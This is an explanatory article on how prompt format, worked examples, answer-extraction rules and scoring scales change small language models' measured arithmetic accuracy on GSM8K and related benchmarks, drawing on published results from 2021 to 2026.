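# How prompting changes measured arithmetic in small language models: direct answers, chain of thought and worked examples

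## What an arithmetic score measures and how the prompt enters it

A language model is a program that continues a piece of text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. To measure a model's arithmetic, researchers run it on a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with known answers, and report the percentage it gets right. The prompt is the text they give the model, which contains the question and usually something more, such as an instruction, a phrase to continue from, or sometimes a few solved problems. Changing the prompt can shift the score by tens of percentage points, even though the model stays the same. Elicitation is the usual term for everything researchers do at test time to bring out a model's abilities. Among small language models (here, those with up to about 8 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts), the same change of prompt raises some models' scores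 and lowers others'.

The best-known arithmetic benchmark is GSM8K, which Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues introduced in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021). It contains about 8,500 grade-school word problems written by people, each taking two to eight steps of basic arithmetic, and 1,319 of them form the test set. The team estimated that fewer than 2% of the problems have errors that break them, so even a perfect solver might score slightly below 100%. The paper also gives early evidence of how much the form of the answer matters. A 6-billion-parameter model scored 20.6% when trained to write out full solutions and 5.2% when trained to output only the final number. That gap came from training, but a year later other researchers got larger gaps by changing only the prompt.

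### One problem, four prompts

In an invented problem in the style of GSM8K, a baker fills 6 trays with 12 rolls each, sells 42 rolls and gives a third of the rest to a neighbour. The baker starts with 72 rolls, has 30 after the sale, gives away 10 and has 20 left.

The barest way to ask is zero-shot direct. "Zero-shot" means that the prompt contains no solved problems, and "direct" that the model must give the number at once, with no written working before it:

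> A baker fills 6 trays with 12 rolls each. She sells 42 rolls and gives a third of the rest to a neighbour. How many rolls does she have left? The answer is

Few-shot direct prompting puts some solved problems, or exemplars, ahead of the question. Four to eight is typical; one will do here.

> A shop has 4 boxes of 10 pencils. Ben buys 7 pencils. How many pencils remain? The answer is 33.
>
> A baker fills 6 trays with 12 rolls each. She sells 42 rolls and gives a third of the rest to a neighbour. How many rolls does she have left? The answer is

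The exemplar shows the format and the kind of task, but not how to get from 4, 10 and 7 to 33. The model still has to produce the answer without writing out intermediate steps.

Zero-shot chain of thought (CoT) drops the exemplars and invites the model to write intermediate steps before its final answer. The famous wording comes from Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*:

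> A baker fills 6 trays with 12 rolls each. She sells 42 rolls and gives a third of the rest to a neighbour. How many rolls does she have left? Let's think step by step.

Their method runs the model twice. After the model writes its working, the program feeds the whole text back in with a closing phrase such as "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is", and takes the number the model writes next as its answer.

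Few-shot CoT, the method of Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, uses exemplars that show the working:

> A shop has 4 boxes of 10 pencils. Ben buys 7 pencils. How many pencils remain? Four boxes of 10 make 4 × 10 = 40 pencils. Ben buys 7, which leaves 40 − 7 = 33. The answer is 33.
>
> A baker fills 6 trays with 12 rolls each. She sells 42 rolls and gives a third of the rest to a neighbour. How many rolls does she have left?

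Exemplars like this demonstrate a method and end in a set phrase that the scoring program uses to find the answer. A higher score could be due to either.

So there are two separate choices here: whether the model may write out its working, and whether it sees exemplars. Kojima and colleagues ran all four combinations on GSM8K with one model, OpenAI's text-davinci-002 (a large model, at roughly 175 billion parameters):

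| GSM8K score | Direct answer | Chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| No exemplars | 10.4% | 40.7% |
| Eight exemplars | 15.6% | 48.7% |

Written working adds about 30 points without exemplars and 33 with them. Exemplars add 5 points to direct answers and 8 to written working. Studies often fill in only part of this table. Wei and colleagues tested only the bottom row. Comparing just the top left cell with the bottom right shows a gain of 38 points, but not how much of it came from each choice. Ordinary test software also combines the choices. The GSM8K default in EvalScope, an evaluation toolkit, supplies four exemplars with their reasoning, then tells the model to reason step by step and put the answer in a LaTeX box. This is a sensible way to get a high score, but it can't show what each part of the prompt contributed.

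Small changes in wording also affect the score. The 10.4% in the table comes from a direct prompt whose closing phrase asked for Arabic numerals. The same model scored 12.5% when the closing phrase was just "The answer is", which the exemplars also use. Against that baseline, the exemplars add 3 points to direct answers instead of 5.

### From the response to the score

The evaluator also has to decide how to format these prompts for the model. A base model has completed only the first stage of training, learning to continue text. Developers turn it into an instruction-tuned model by training it further to follow requests, usually on conversations. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a documentation page for a widely used software library, explains that the model still receives a conversation as a single sequence of tokens. A chat template adds special markers that show where the user's message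 begins and where the reply should start. Different models use different markers, even when they were trained from the same base model, and the page warns that using the wrong ones can make performance drastically worse.

An instruction-tuned model does not always score higher with its own template. *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026) reports a test of six models on 200 mathematics questions, with the content of the prompt fixed at one exemplar. Adding each model's own template lowered accuracy for all six, usually by a lot. This doesn't contradict the other source, because using the wrong template is different from using none. With only 200 questions, the size of each drop is uncertain, but chance is unlikely to explain a drop in all six models.

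Instruction tuning may have little effect on GSM8K scores. *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?* (2026) compares tuned and base models on GSM8K with eight CoT exemplars and finds similar scores, with only marginal gains from tuning among small models. On the harder MATH-500, however, the tuned version of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model reached 67.2%, while the base version reached 29.0%. For those scores, a question counted as solved if any of 20 attempts was right, a much more forgiving standard than the usual single try.

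Next the model generates its response. Under greedy decoding it takes the most probable token at every step, so a repeat run should give the same text. Under sampling it draws tokens at random according to their probabilities, so two runs can end in different answers. The evaluator also sets a length limit, and a response that hits the limit before reaching an answer usually scores zero. Jo, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Finding Answers in Thought Matters*, allowed 4,096 tokens on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Qwen3-8B left its reasoning unfinished in 6.2% of cases. Models usually failed to finish because they had begun to repeat themselves. Direct answers almost never reach the limit, so when CoT is compared with direct answering, the limit mainly lowers the CoT score.

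Then comes answer extraction, the rule by which the scoring program picks the final answer out of the text. Suppose the model responds to the baker problem like this:

> 6 × 12 = 72 rolls. After the sale, 72 − 42 = 30 remain. A third of 30 is 10, and 30 − 10 = 20. So she has 20 rolls left, having given her neighbour 10.

Every step and the answer are right, but a rule that takes the last number in the text returns 10, and the program marks the response wrong. A rule that takes the first number returns 6. For their few-shot prompts, Kojima and colleagues looked for the words "The answer is" and, if they were missing, searched backwards from the end, which also gives 10 here. The scoring code in XTuner, a library for training models, has a "flexible" setting that takes the last number and a "strict" setting that accepts only a number after four hash signs, so it finds no answer in this response.

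A model that had answered only "20" would have passed most of these rules. Extraction has more chances to fail on long responses, so part of any measured difference between direct answering and CoT can come from how accurately the program extracts the answers. The effect can be large. Jo and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B's score on GSM8K ranged from 1.7% to 91.9% depending on the extraction rule.

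The last step is exact match. The program compares the extracted string with the reference answer, usually after removing characters such as dollar signs and commas, and gives a score of one or zero. The working doesn't affect the score, so a model can get a point by luck, although this seems to be rare with free-form numbers. Wei and colleagues read 50 GSM8K solutions in which LaMDA 137B, a Google model, had reached the right number, and found only one or two where it had done so by accident. In one of these, 36 penguins are sunbathing, a third leave to swim and another third to eat. The model calculated that 12 had gone to eat, stopped there, and gave 12 as the number still sunbathing, which happens to be correct.

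A fixed evaluation protocol applies the same prompt, worked examples, length limit and answer-extraction rule to every model. Each of these settings may suit some models better than others.

### Benchmarks by number of steps

How much written working can help depends on how many steps a question takes. Questions in the common benchmarks take anywhere from a single operation to eight steps. Two of the benchmarks below, SingleOp and MultiArith, are parts of a larger collection called MAWPS. The question counts come from Wei and colleagues.

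| Benchmark | Steps | Questions | Typical content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare sums | Usually one operation | Varies | 47 × 6, with no story around it |
| SingleOp | One | 562 | 7 bottle caps in a box, 7 more go in |
| SVAMP | Mostly one or two | 1,000 | DVDs at 76 dollars a pack, less a 25-dollar discount |
| ASDiv | Mostly one or two | 2,096 | Marin has nine balls and Ellen six more than that |
| MultiArith | Two or more | 600 | 42 red and 7 green apples, 9 students take one each |
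| GSM8K | Two to eight | 1,319 | Profit on a house after repairs and a 150% rise in value |

For Google's PaLM 540B, a very large model, the benefit of written working depended on the test set. With few-shot prompts, it scored 94.1% on the one-step problems in SingleOp whether or not the exemplars included working, but on MultiArith the working raised its score from 42.2% to 94.7%. A researcher who tested this model only on one-step problems could easily conclude that CoT is useless, but could conclude the opposite from GSM8K alone. Most models under 10 billion parameters in the same 2022 experiments did worse with written working.

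Word problems also measure much more than arithmetic. Wei and colleagues examined 50 wrong GSM8K solutions from LaMDA 137B and sorted them by the repair each needed. In 8% of them, the only fault was a miscalculation. In another 16%, the model had put a wrong number into otherwise sound reasoning, and in 22% it had left out a step. The remaining 54% needed heavy rewriting, nearly always because the model had misunderstood part of the question. For that model, at least, GSM8K scores measured reading and planning more than calculation. Bare sums test calculation better because they remove the reading, but for the same reason they are poor predictors of GSM8K performance.

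### Three ways to state a gain

An elicitation gain is the change in a model's score when one way of asking replaces another. Write p₀ for the share of questions the model gets right under the old prompt and p₁ for the share under the new one. Then the gain can be

- a difference in percentage points, 100 × (p₁ − p₀);
- a ratio, p₁ / p₀;
- a change in log-odds, ln[p₁ / (1 − p₁)] − ln[p₀ / (1 − p₀)], where the odds are the number of right answers per wrong one.

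All three agree on whether a model gained or lost. They need not agree on which of several models gained the most. Here are three invented models that move from direct answers to CoT:

| Model | Direct | CoT | Points | Ratio | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 65% | **+25** | 1.63 | +1.02 |
| B | 4% | 12% | +8 | **3.00** | +1.19 |
| C | 80% | 95% | +15 | 1.19 | **+1.56** |

Model A gained the most points, and Model B's score tripled. Model C's error rate fell from 20% to 5%, which is the largest gain of the three on the log-odds scale.

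This happens with real data as well. In the text-davinci-002 results above, exemplars added 8.0 points with written working and 5.2 with direct answers. But the gain was larger for direct answers when measured as a ratio (1.50 against 1.20) or in log-odds (0.47 against 0.32). Whether exemplars help more when the model can write out its working therefore depends on the scale.

Medical statisticians have long known about this problem. *Design and analysis of factorial clinical trials*, which covers trials where patients get one treatment, the other, both or neither, defines the interaction between treatments separately on each of these three scales. *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* points out that if two factors both affect an outcome, the effect of one will always vary with the other on the additive scale, the multiplicative scale or both. If the two factors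 are the prompt and the model, it is almost mathematically certain that some models will gain more than others on at least one scale. Saying that some models gain more is therefore informative only if the scale is specified or the difference holds on all three.

Studies usually report the change in score between two prompts in percentage points, which are easy to read but limit the possible change near the ends of the range. A model already at 90%, for example, cannot gain 20 points. Ratios can make a small gain look large when the starting score is close to zero. Log-odds treat the two ends alike, but few readers find them intuitive, and they are undefined at exactly 0% or 100%. Whichever unit a study uses, it should report both raw scores so that readers can calculate the others.

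### Sampling error and paired comparison

A benchmark is a sample. Another 1,319 problems of the same kind would have given a somewhat different score. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out the standard treatment: imagine that the questions come at random from a much larger pool, and ask how far the score might be from the score on the whole pool. For answers that are either right or wrong, the standard error is

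SE = √( p(1 − p) / n )

where p is the share of right answers and n the number of questions. The 95% margin is 1.96 standard errors either way. At 50% accuracy, where the margin is widest, it comes to about 2.7 points for the 1,319 questions of GSM8K. For a test of 238 questions it is 6.4. Published scores often leave this out; *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for such calculations, complains that the field has largely treated a noisy estimate as if it were an exact measurement.

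A gain is the difference between two noisy scores. If the scores came from separate sets of questions, the standard error of the difference would be √(SE₁² + SE₂²). With both scores near 50%, the margin would be about 3.8 points on GSM8K and 9.0 on a set of 238 questions. But people nearly always compare two prompts on the same questions, and this formula ignores the fact that a hard question tends to be hard under both prompts. If the sample happens to contain too many hard questions, both scores drop and the difference between them barely changes.

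The remedy is to compare the prompts question by question. Suppose a model answers 119 of 238 questions correctly with a direct prompt and 133 with CoT. The gain of 5.9 points looks like noise against the unpaired margin of 9.0. But suppose also that CoT got 24 questions right that the direct prompt got wrong, and got 10 wrong that the direct prompt got right. The other 204 had the same result under both prompts, so they don't show which is better. The paired standard error depends almost entirely on the 34 that changed, and the margin shrinks to 4.7 points, which is smaller than the gain. If those counts had been 60 and 46 instead, the two scores would be the same, but the paired margin would be 8.4 points and the gain could easily be chance.

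*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) shows how much pairing helps on HumanEval, a programming benchmark of 164 questions. For models scoring near 50%, a difference must be about 11 points to reach significance at the usual 5% level in an unpaired test, and about 8 in a paired test. Pairing and also averaging over repeated answers to each question lowers this to between 2 and 4 points. From a very large number of model pairs, Wang also derives a rule of thumb that the paired standard error of a difference is roughly the standard error of a single score. On GSM8K that would mean a margin near 2.7 points instead of 3.8. However, the pairs were mostly different models, and the answers from two prompts given to one model could agree more or less closely than theirs.

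This matters little for a gain of 30 points, but a lot for the gains of 2 or 3 points that studies report for a better set of exemplars or a new closing phrase. For example, when Kojima and colleagues changed the closing phrase, the score rose from 10.4% to 12.5%. On 1,319 questions the unpaired margin at those scores is about 2.4 points, so the change of 2.1 falls just inside it. A paired test might well settle the matter, but it requires a record of which questions the model got right under each phrase, which can't be recovered from the two percentages.

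## The 2022 experiments in which written working lowered small models' scores

The belief that chain of thought helps only very large models comes from the paper that made the method famous. Wei and colleagues tested models from about 350 million to 540 billion parameters and concluded that written working raises scores only at around 100 billion. Srivastava, Cao and Wang (2025), in *Towards Reasoning Ability of Small Language Models*, still described this as the long-standing view of reasoning in language models, although other researchers had begun to challenge it by then. The full 2022 results are much less consistent than the conclusion suggests, and some of the drops in score probably have little to do with reasoning.

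### Direct and CoT exemplars on GSM8K

Wei and colleagues gave every model the same questions and the same eight exemplars, once with only the answers and once with working. They wrote the working by hand and did not tune it. The exemplars are easy and take only one or two steps each. In one, a grove has 15 trees before planting and 21 after, and the working is 21 − 15 = 6. They used the same eight exemplars for every benchmark except AQuA, a multiple-choice algebra test, for which they used four solved questions from its training set.

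All models used greedy decoding. The LaMDA scores are averages over five random orders of the exemplars, while the other models' scores come from a single order. Wei and colleagues presumed the sizes of the GPT models.

| GSM8K score | Direct | CoT | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 350M | 2.2% | 0.5% | −1.7 |
| LaMDA 420M | 2.6% | 0.4% | −2.2 |
| GPT 1.3B | 2.4% | 0.5% | −1.9 |
| LaMDA 2B | 3.6% | 1.9% | −1.7 |
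| GPT 6.7B | 4.0% | 2.4% | −1.6 |
| LaMDA 8B | 3.2% | 1.6% | −1.6 |
| PaLM 8B | 4.9% | 4.1% | −0.8 |
| UL2 20B | 4.1% | 4.4% | +0.3 |
| PaLM 62B | 9.6% | 29.9% | +20.3 |
| LaMDA 68B | 5.7% | 8.2% | +2.5 |
| LaMDA 137B | 6.5% | 14.3% | +7.8 |
| GPT 175B | 15.6% | 46.9% | +31.3 |
| PaLM 540B | 17.9% | 56.9% | +39.0 |

Wei and colleagues called chain of thought an emergent ability, meaning that nobody could have predicted its success in large models by extrapolating from small ones. They read the small models' written working and found it fluent but illogical.

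All seven models under 10 billion parameters lost points on GSM8K. For six of them, the loss is larger than the unpaired 95% margin, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The exception is PaLM 8B, which lost 0.8 points against a margin of about 1.6. The losses are small in points because these models already scored very low. LaMDA 420M, for example, went from about 34 right answers out of 1,319 to about 5. That loss is far smaller in points than PaLM 540B's gain of 39, but the two changes are about the same size in log-odds, at −1.9 and +1.8.

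Those 34 answers are weak evidence. A model that answers every question with a plausible small number will sometimes be right, and such guesses could account for most of a 2.6% score. GSM8K was too hard for these models to show whether written working could help them, so the easier benchmarks are a better test.

### Gains well below 100 billion parameters

On the easier benchmarks, chain of thought (CoT) raised some models' scores and lowered those of others nearly the same size. Each cell below gives the direct score and then the CoT score, in percent. The MAWPS figure is the average of four parts, including MultiArith.

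| Model | MultiArith | MAWPS | ASDiv | SVAMP | AQuA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 6.7B | 4.5 → 2.8 | 8.8 → 3.5 | 8.6 → 3.6 | 6.1 → 3.1 | 15.4 → 13.4 |
| LaMDA 8B | 5.2 → 2.4 | 5.3 → 4.8 | 5.9 → 5.0 | 4.3 → 3.4 | 22.8 → 18.6 |
| PaLM 8B | 4.2 → 15.8 | 26.2 → 30.5 | 23.7 → 25.2 | 15.1 → 16.8 | 19.3 → 21.7 |
| UL2 20B | 5.0 → 10.7 | 16.6 → 19.1 | 16.0 → 16.9 | 10.1 → 12.5 | 20.5 → 23.6 |
| PaLM 62B | 7.3 → 73.7 | 61.8 → 80.3 | 58.7 → 61.9 | 48.2 → 46.7 | 25.6 → 22.4 |

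PaLM 8B scored higher with written working on all five benchmarks. Its gains on SVAMP, ASDiv and AQuA are small enough to be due to chance, but on MultiArith it went from about 25 correct answers out of 600 to about 95. MultiArith accounts for about two thirds of its gain on MAWPS. LaMDA 8B, with the same number of parameters and the same exemplars, scored lower on every benchmark, as did GPT 6.7B. GPT 6.7B's clearest loss was on the one-step problems of SingleOp, where it fell from 13.5% to 3.9%.

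PaLM 62B's results are even harder to reconcile with a threshold near 100 billion parameters. With written working, its GSM8K score tripled and its MultiArith score rose by 66 points. LaMDA 137B, with more than twice as many parameters, gained only 8 points on GSM8K and 37 on MultiArith. The summary still fits the GSM8K results for LaMDA and GPT reasonably well.

Wei and colleagues also ran a variation in which a Python program recalculated every equation in the model's working and carried the corrected results forward. The results show that arithmetic mistakes were one thing holding back the mid-sized models. PaLM 540B's SVAMP score rose only from 79.0% to 79.8%, but UL2 20B's more than doubled, from 12.5% to 28.3%, and its MAWPS score rose from 19.1% to 42.7%. UL2 had often set up the right sum and then miscalculated it, and every extra step in a solution is another chance to do that. On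 GSM8K, however, the correction raised UL2's score only from 4.4% to 6.9%, so most of its errors there had other causes.

### Which part of the working helps

Written working could raise a score for several reasons. It produces an equation, it gives the model more tokens to compute with, and it may remind the model of relevant knowledge. Wei and colleagues tried to separate these by changing the exemplars for LaMDA 137B:

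| Exemplars show | GSM8K | SVAMP | ASDiv | MAWPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 6.5% | 29.5% | 40.1% | 43.2% |
| Equation, then answer | 5.4% | 35.1% | 45.9% | 50.1% |
| Row of dots, then answer | 6.4% | 28.0% | 39.4% | 41.3% |
| Answer, then working | 6.1% | 30.7% | 38.6% | 43.6% |
| Working, then answer | 14.3% | 36.7% | 46.6% | 57.9% |

Prompting for an equation alone tests whether written working helps only because it contains an equation. This gave no benefit on GSM8K, but nearly the full benefit of written working on SVAMP and ASDiv, where most problems take one or two steps. Wei and colleagues attribute this to GSM8K questions being too hard to turn directly into an equation. In their example, Mike scores 4 points in the first 20 minutes of a ping-pong session and 25% more in the second 20. Prompted for only an equation, LaMDA wrote (4 + 20 * 0.25) = 6, using the minutes where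 it needed the points. The expression happens to equal 9, the correct total, but LaMDA miscalculated it. With full working, it calculated 5 points for the second half and 9 in total.

The dots were a test of whether extra computation alone improves scores. A language model does a fixed amount of computation for each token, so a longer response gives it more computation before it answers. The exemplars had one dot for every character in the equation, and scores stayed at or slightly below the level for direct answers. This rules out a benefit from that many empty tokens, but full working is usually much longer than an equation, so more dots could still help.

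Putting the answer before the working tests whether the exemplars help just by being in the prompt. The model can still draw on all eight worked solutions, but it must answer before writing any steps of its own. Its scores again stayed close to the scores for direct answers, which means the gain depends on the model writing the steps first.

The researchers did not test these variations on a small model, where the equation result may well differ. In *Small Language Models are Equation Reasoners*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024) trained four versions of T5, a Google model, to solve GSM8K problems either in ordinary sentences or in equations alone. Equations gave higher scores at every size, including 17% against 13% for the 220-million-parameter version and 10% against 7% for the 16-million-parameter version. They attribute the gap to the many ways of wording the same step, which they say confuse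 a very small model. Because the study trained the models to use each format instead of prompting them, it does not contradict the 2022 results, but it suggests that full sentences are not always the best form of working for a small model.

Scores also depend on how the working in the exemplars is written. When two other members of Wei's team wrote the working for the same eight problems, LaMDA 137B scored 15.5% and 17.6% on GSM8K, compared with 14.3% for the original working. A terse version scored 11.1%. All of these beat the direct score of 6.5%, but the best and worst sets differ by 6.5 points, which is not much less than the 7.8-point gain from CoT with the original working. The small models' losses were all measured with one set of exemplars.

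### Responses with no answer in them

AQuA gives five options per question, so a model that picks letters at random should score about 20%. LaMDA 420M scored 23.5% with direct exemplars, which is close to chance, but 8.3% with chain-of-thought exemplars. Random guessing would almost never score that low on 254 questions.

The score was probably below chance because many responses contained no letter the scoring program could use. Poor reasoning doesn't easily explain it, because a model that reasons its way to an arbitrary letter is still right about one time in five. If LaMDA's usable answers were no better than guesses, it gave them only about 40% of the time. Wei and colleagues note that small models often gave no final answer that could be parsed, because they repeated themselves or never reached a conclusion.

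The results on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions about general knowledge, are more extreme. GPT 350M scored 20.6% with direct exemplars and 0.9% with CoT exemplars. Nearly all of the CoT responses must have lacked a usable answer, because bad reasoning alone can't make a model wrong on 99% of yes-or-no questions. Direct prompts could fail in the same way. On another yes-or-no test, which asks whether a sentence about sports is plausible, GPT 1.3B scored 0.0% with direct exemplars and 26.9% with CoT exemplars.

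An experiment by Kojima and colleagues happens to provide a check for arithmetic. They ran the same OpenAI models on MultiArith with the same eight exemplars and greedy decoding, but their rule for extracting answers could fall back on the last number in the text.

| MultiArith, few-shot | Direct, Wei | Direct, Kojima | CoT, Wei | CoT, Kojima |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 350M | 2.3% | 3.0% | 0.8% | 2.5% |
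| GPT 1.3B | 2.2% | 2.2% | 0.5% | 2.5% |
| GPT 6.7B | 4.5% | 4.8% | 2.8% | 3.8% |
| GPT 175B | 33.8% | 33.7% | 91.7% | 93.0% |

The two teams' direct scores nearly agree, and so do their CoT scores for the largest model. Only the small models' CoT scores differ much, and they are always higher in Kojima's version. Wei and colleagues measured losses of 1.5 to 1.7 points. In Kojima's version the losses are a point or less, and GPT 1.3B gains slightly. These differences amount to 6 to 12 questions out of 600, so they are weak evidence. Still, the most likely cause is the fallback rule, which recovers answers from responses that end in the wrong format. If so, answer extraction caused some of the apparent harm that written working did to small models.

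Even with the more generous rule, the small models got about 97% of these problems wrong.

### "Let's think step by step" at different sizes

Kojima and colleagues also tested their zero-shot method across sizes. Its second prompt, which asks directly for a number, makes a missing answer much less likely, although the working could still run into a length limit of 128 tokens for most models. The results on MultiArith were:

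| Model | Zero-shot direct | Zero-shot CoT |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 0.3B | 2.0% | 1.7% |
| GPT-3 1.3B | 1.3% | 2.2% |
| GPT-2 1.5B | 3.2% | 2.2% |
| GPT-Neo 2.7B | 3.0% | 1.3% |
| GPT-J 6B | 2.7% | 2.5% |
| GPT-3 6.7B | 1.5% | 2.3% |
| T0 11B | 2.8% | 3.2% |
| OPT 13B | 3.7% | 2.2% |
| GPT-3 175B | 3.3% | 19.0% |
| text-davinci-001 | 8.0% | 47.8% |
| text-davinci-002 | 17.7% | 78.7% |

With this prompt, written working had no clear effect on the scores of models with up to 13 billion parameters. None of their scores changed by more than 1.7 points, which is about what chance can produce on 600 questions when scores are this low.

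The models in the last three rows are all thought to have about 175 billion parameters, but their gains from written working are 16, 40 and 61 points. The first is the original GPT-3. OpenAI trained the other two further to follow instructions, and used more recent training data for text-davinci-002 than for its predecessor. If the presumed sizes are right, differences in training alone changed the gain by a factor of almost four, which makes the bottom rows weaker evidence for a size threshold than they first appear.

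The model size at which CoT appears to start helping also depends on the prompt. In the zero-shot test on GSM8K, adding "Let's think step by step" raised PaLM 62B's score from 7.0% to 10.5% and PaLM 8B's from 2.1% to 2.4%. With Wei's exemplars, PaLM 62B's score had risen from 9.6% to 29.9%. From the zero-shot results alone, a researcher might have concluded that 62 billion parameters are too few for CoT to help much.

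Kojima and colleagues tried 16 phrases on text-davinci-002, a very large model. With the nine that encouraged reasoning, the model scored between 45.7% and 78.7% on MultiArith, and "Let's think step by step" gave the highest score. With "Abrakadabra!" it scored 15.5%, slightly below its score with the direct prompt. A different phrase might have suited the small models better, since the best one was chosen using a very large model.

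### Why the threshold did not last

Wei and colleagues cautioned that larger models usually get more training computation too, so an apparent effect of size may be an effect of training. They also read 45 wrong solutions from PaLM 62B. In 20 the model had misunderstood the question, in 18 it had left out a step, and the other 7 had various faults. PaLM 540B fixed a substantial share of each kind. In one of these problems, Tracy cuts a 4-foot wire into 6-inch pieces. PaLM 62B multiplied 4 by 6 and answered 24, while PaLM 540B converted the wire's length to 48 inches first and answered 8. A model may not need hundreds of billions of parameters to learn this conversion. More training on similar problems might work just as well.

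Later small models got that practice. Zhao, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *MobileLLM-R1*, report GSM8K scores for recent base models, all with eight exemplars:

| Base model | Parameters | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| MobileLLM-R1-140M | 0.14 billion | 16.3% |
| MobileLLM-R1-360M | 0.36 billion | 39.4% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.49 billion | 41.8% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.60 billion | 60.9% |
| MobileLLM-R1-950M | 0.95 billion | 61.6% |
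| Gemma 3 1B | 1.00 billion | 2.4% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1.24 billion | 6.8% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.54 billion | 68.4% |

Qwen3-0.6B scored higher than PaLM 540B had in 2022, with about 1/900 as many parameters. Alibaba trained the Qwen3 models on 36 trillion tokens, while Google had trained PaLM on about 780 billion. These are scores under a single prompt, so they don't measure how much the written working contributed. But they show that a model can solve multi-step problems at a size where the 2022 models solved almost none.

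The amount of data is only part of the explanation. MobileLLM-R1-950M matched Qwen3-0.6B on GSM8K after pretraining on 4.2 trillion carefully chosen tokens, less than an eighth as many as Qwen3-0.6B. Zhao and colleagues took more than a third of the text in the second half of pretraining from mathematical collections, and nearly half in the last stage before the base-model tests. That last stage also included GSM8K's training questions and their worked solutions. The test questions are different, but the model had already been trained on solutions to the same kind of problem.

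Parameter count alone determines little about a model's score. In 2025, the base version of Gemma 3 1B scored 2.4%, the same as GPT 1.3B had scored with direct answers in 2022. The instruction-tuned version, which also has a billion parameters, scored 62.9% without any exemplars. The two Gemma versions differed in both training and prompt, so the 60-point difference doesn't isolate the effect of either.

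Other researchers have looked for a lower threshold. *Unveiling Reasoning Thresholds in Language Models* (2025) reports CoT tests of 23 open models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, results improved markedly above 1.6 billion parameters in all but one family of models. This threshold is about a sixtieth of the 2022 figure, but it probably doesn't apply to arithmetic, where several models in the table above do well with fewer than a billion parameters.

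Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) offer a more general explanation in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*. Developers increasingly prepare models for the kinds of task that benchmarks contain, a practice the paper calls "training on the test task". This is legitimate, unlike training on the test questions themselves, but it makes models hard to compare because some have had much more preparation than others. After adjusting for this difference, they found that reported cases of emergence largely vanished. On MMLU, the general-knowledge test, accuracy began to rise at a much smaller scale, and older and newer models followed the same trend. If arithmetic works the same way, the 2022 threshold marked the size at which a model could manage word problems with little preparation.

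Larger models still score higher when the training is similar. The three MobileLLM-R1 models share a training recipe, and their GSM8K scores rise from 16.3% to 39.4% to 61.6% as parameter count grows from 140 million to 950 million.

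## Direct answers against written working in recent small models

Earlier small models did slightly worse on GSM8K when they wrote out their working, but recent ones depend on it almost completely. In tests from 2026, models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters scored between about 1% and 37% when they had to answer at once, and between 46% and 91% when they could write out their steps. The exact size of the gap is hard to measure because many prompts meant to produce direct answers don't reliably do so.

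### The size of the gap on GSM8K

*Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models* (He, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) tested several instruction-tuned models on the GSM8K test set with two prompts, neither of which included exemplars. The direct prompt told the model to answer without explanations, and the CoT prompt told it to think step by step through three listed stages. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (Kurtulush, 2026) used 800 of the test questions and limited responses to 32 tokens for direct answers and 2,048 for CoT. In this table, the number of questions shows which study a row comes from.

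| Model | Questions | Direct | CoT | Points | Ratio | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 1,319 | 7.9% | 59.7% | +51.8 | 7.6 | +2.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 1,319 | 34.5% | 61.1% | +26.6 | 1.8 | +1.1 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 1,319 | 8.4% | 78.1% | +69.7 | 9.3 | +3.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1,319 | 24.5% | 79.3% | +54.8 | 3.2 | +2.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 800 | 23.1% | 91.1% | +68.0 | 3.9 | +3.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 800 | 13.8% | 73.6% | +59.8 | 5.3 | +2.9 |

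Every gain here is many times larger than the sampling error. Gemma 3 4B gained the most and Qwen3-4B the least, whether the gain is measured in points, as a ratio or in log-odds. The order of the models in between depends on the measure. Qwen2.5-7B gained 16 points more than Qwen3-0.6B, but the ratio for Qwen3-0.6B was nearly twice as large.

Llama 3.1 8B appears twice, and its two direct scores differ by 10.7 points. Chance would rarely produce a difference of more than about 3. The prompts were worded differently, but some of the 24.5% may also have come from written working. The direct responses that He and colleagues collected from this model averaged 17 tokens, with a standard deviation of 34, so some must have been much longer than a number needs to be. Working in one response in six would be enough to account for the difference. Kurtulush limited responses to 32 tokens, which leaves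 room for a short equation but rules out most written working.

Kurtulush gives two reasons to think the 32-token limit did not also lower the direct score by cutting off answers. Under the same limit, the two small models scored 69% and 74% on the multiple-choice questions of MMLU, so 32 tokens were enough to state an answer. Across all the benchmarks except the programming one, the scoring program failed to read only 0.46% of direct responses.

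*The Readout Shortcut* (Liu, 2026) gives indirect evidence for still smaller models. On the first 500 GSM8K test questions, Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 67.0% with CoT, Gemma 2 2B 66.2% and Llama 3.2 1B 45.6%. Liu then retested each model without working on only the questions it had solved with CoT, and they got 10.6%, 1.4% and 1.9% right, respectively. These figures are rough upper limits on the models' overall scores without working, because a model is unlikely to do better on the questions it failed even with working. Llama 3.2 1B therefore probably solves no more than about 2% of GSM8K without working, and Qwen2.5-1.5B no more than about 11%.

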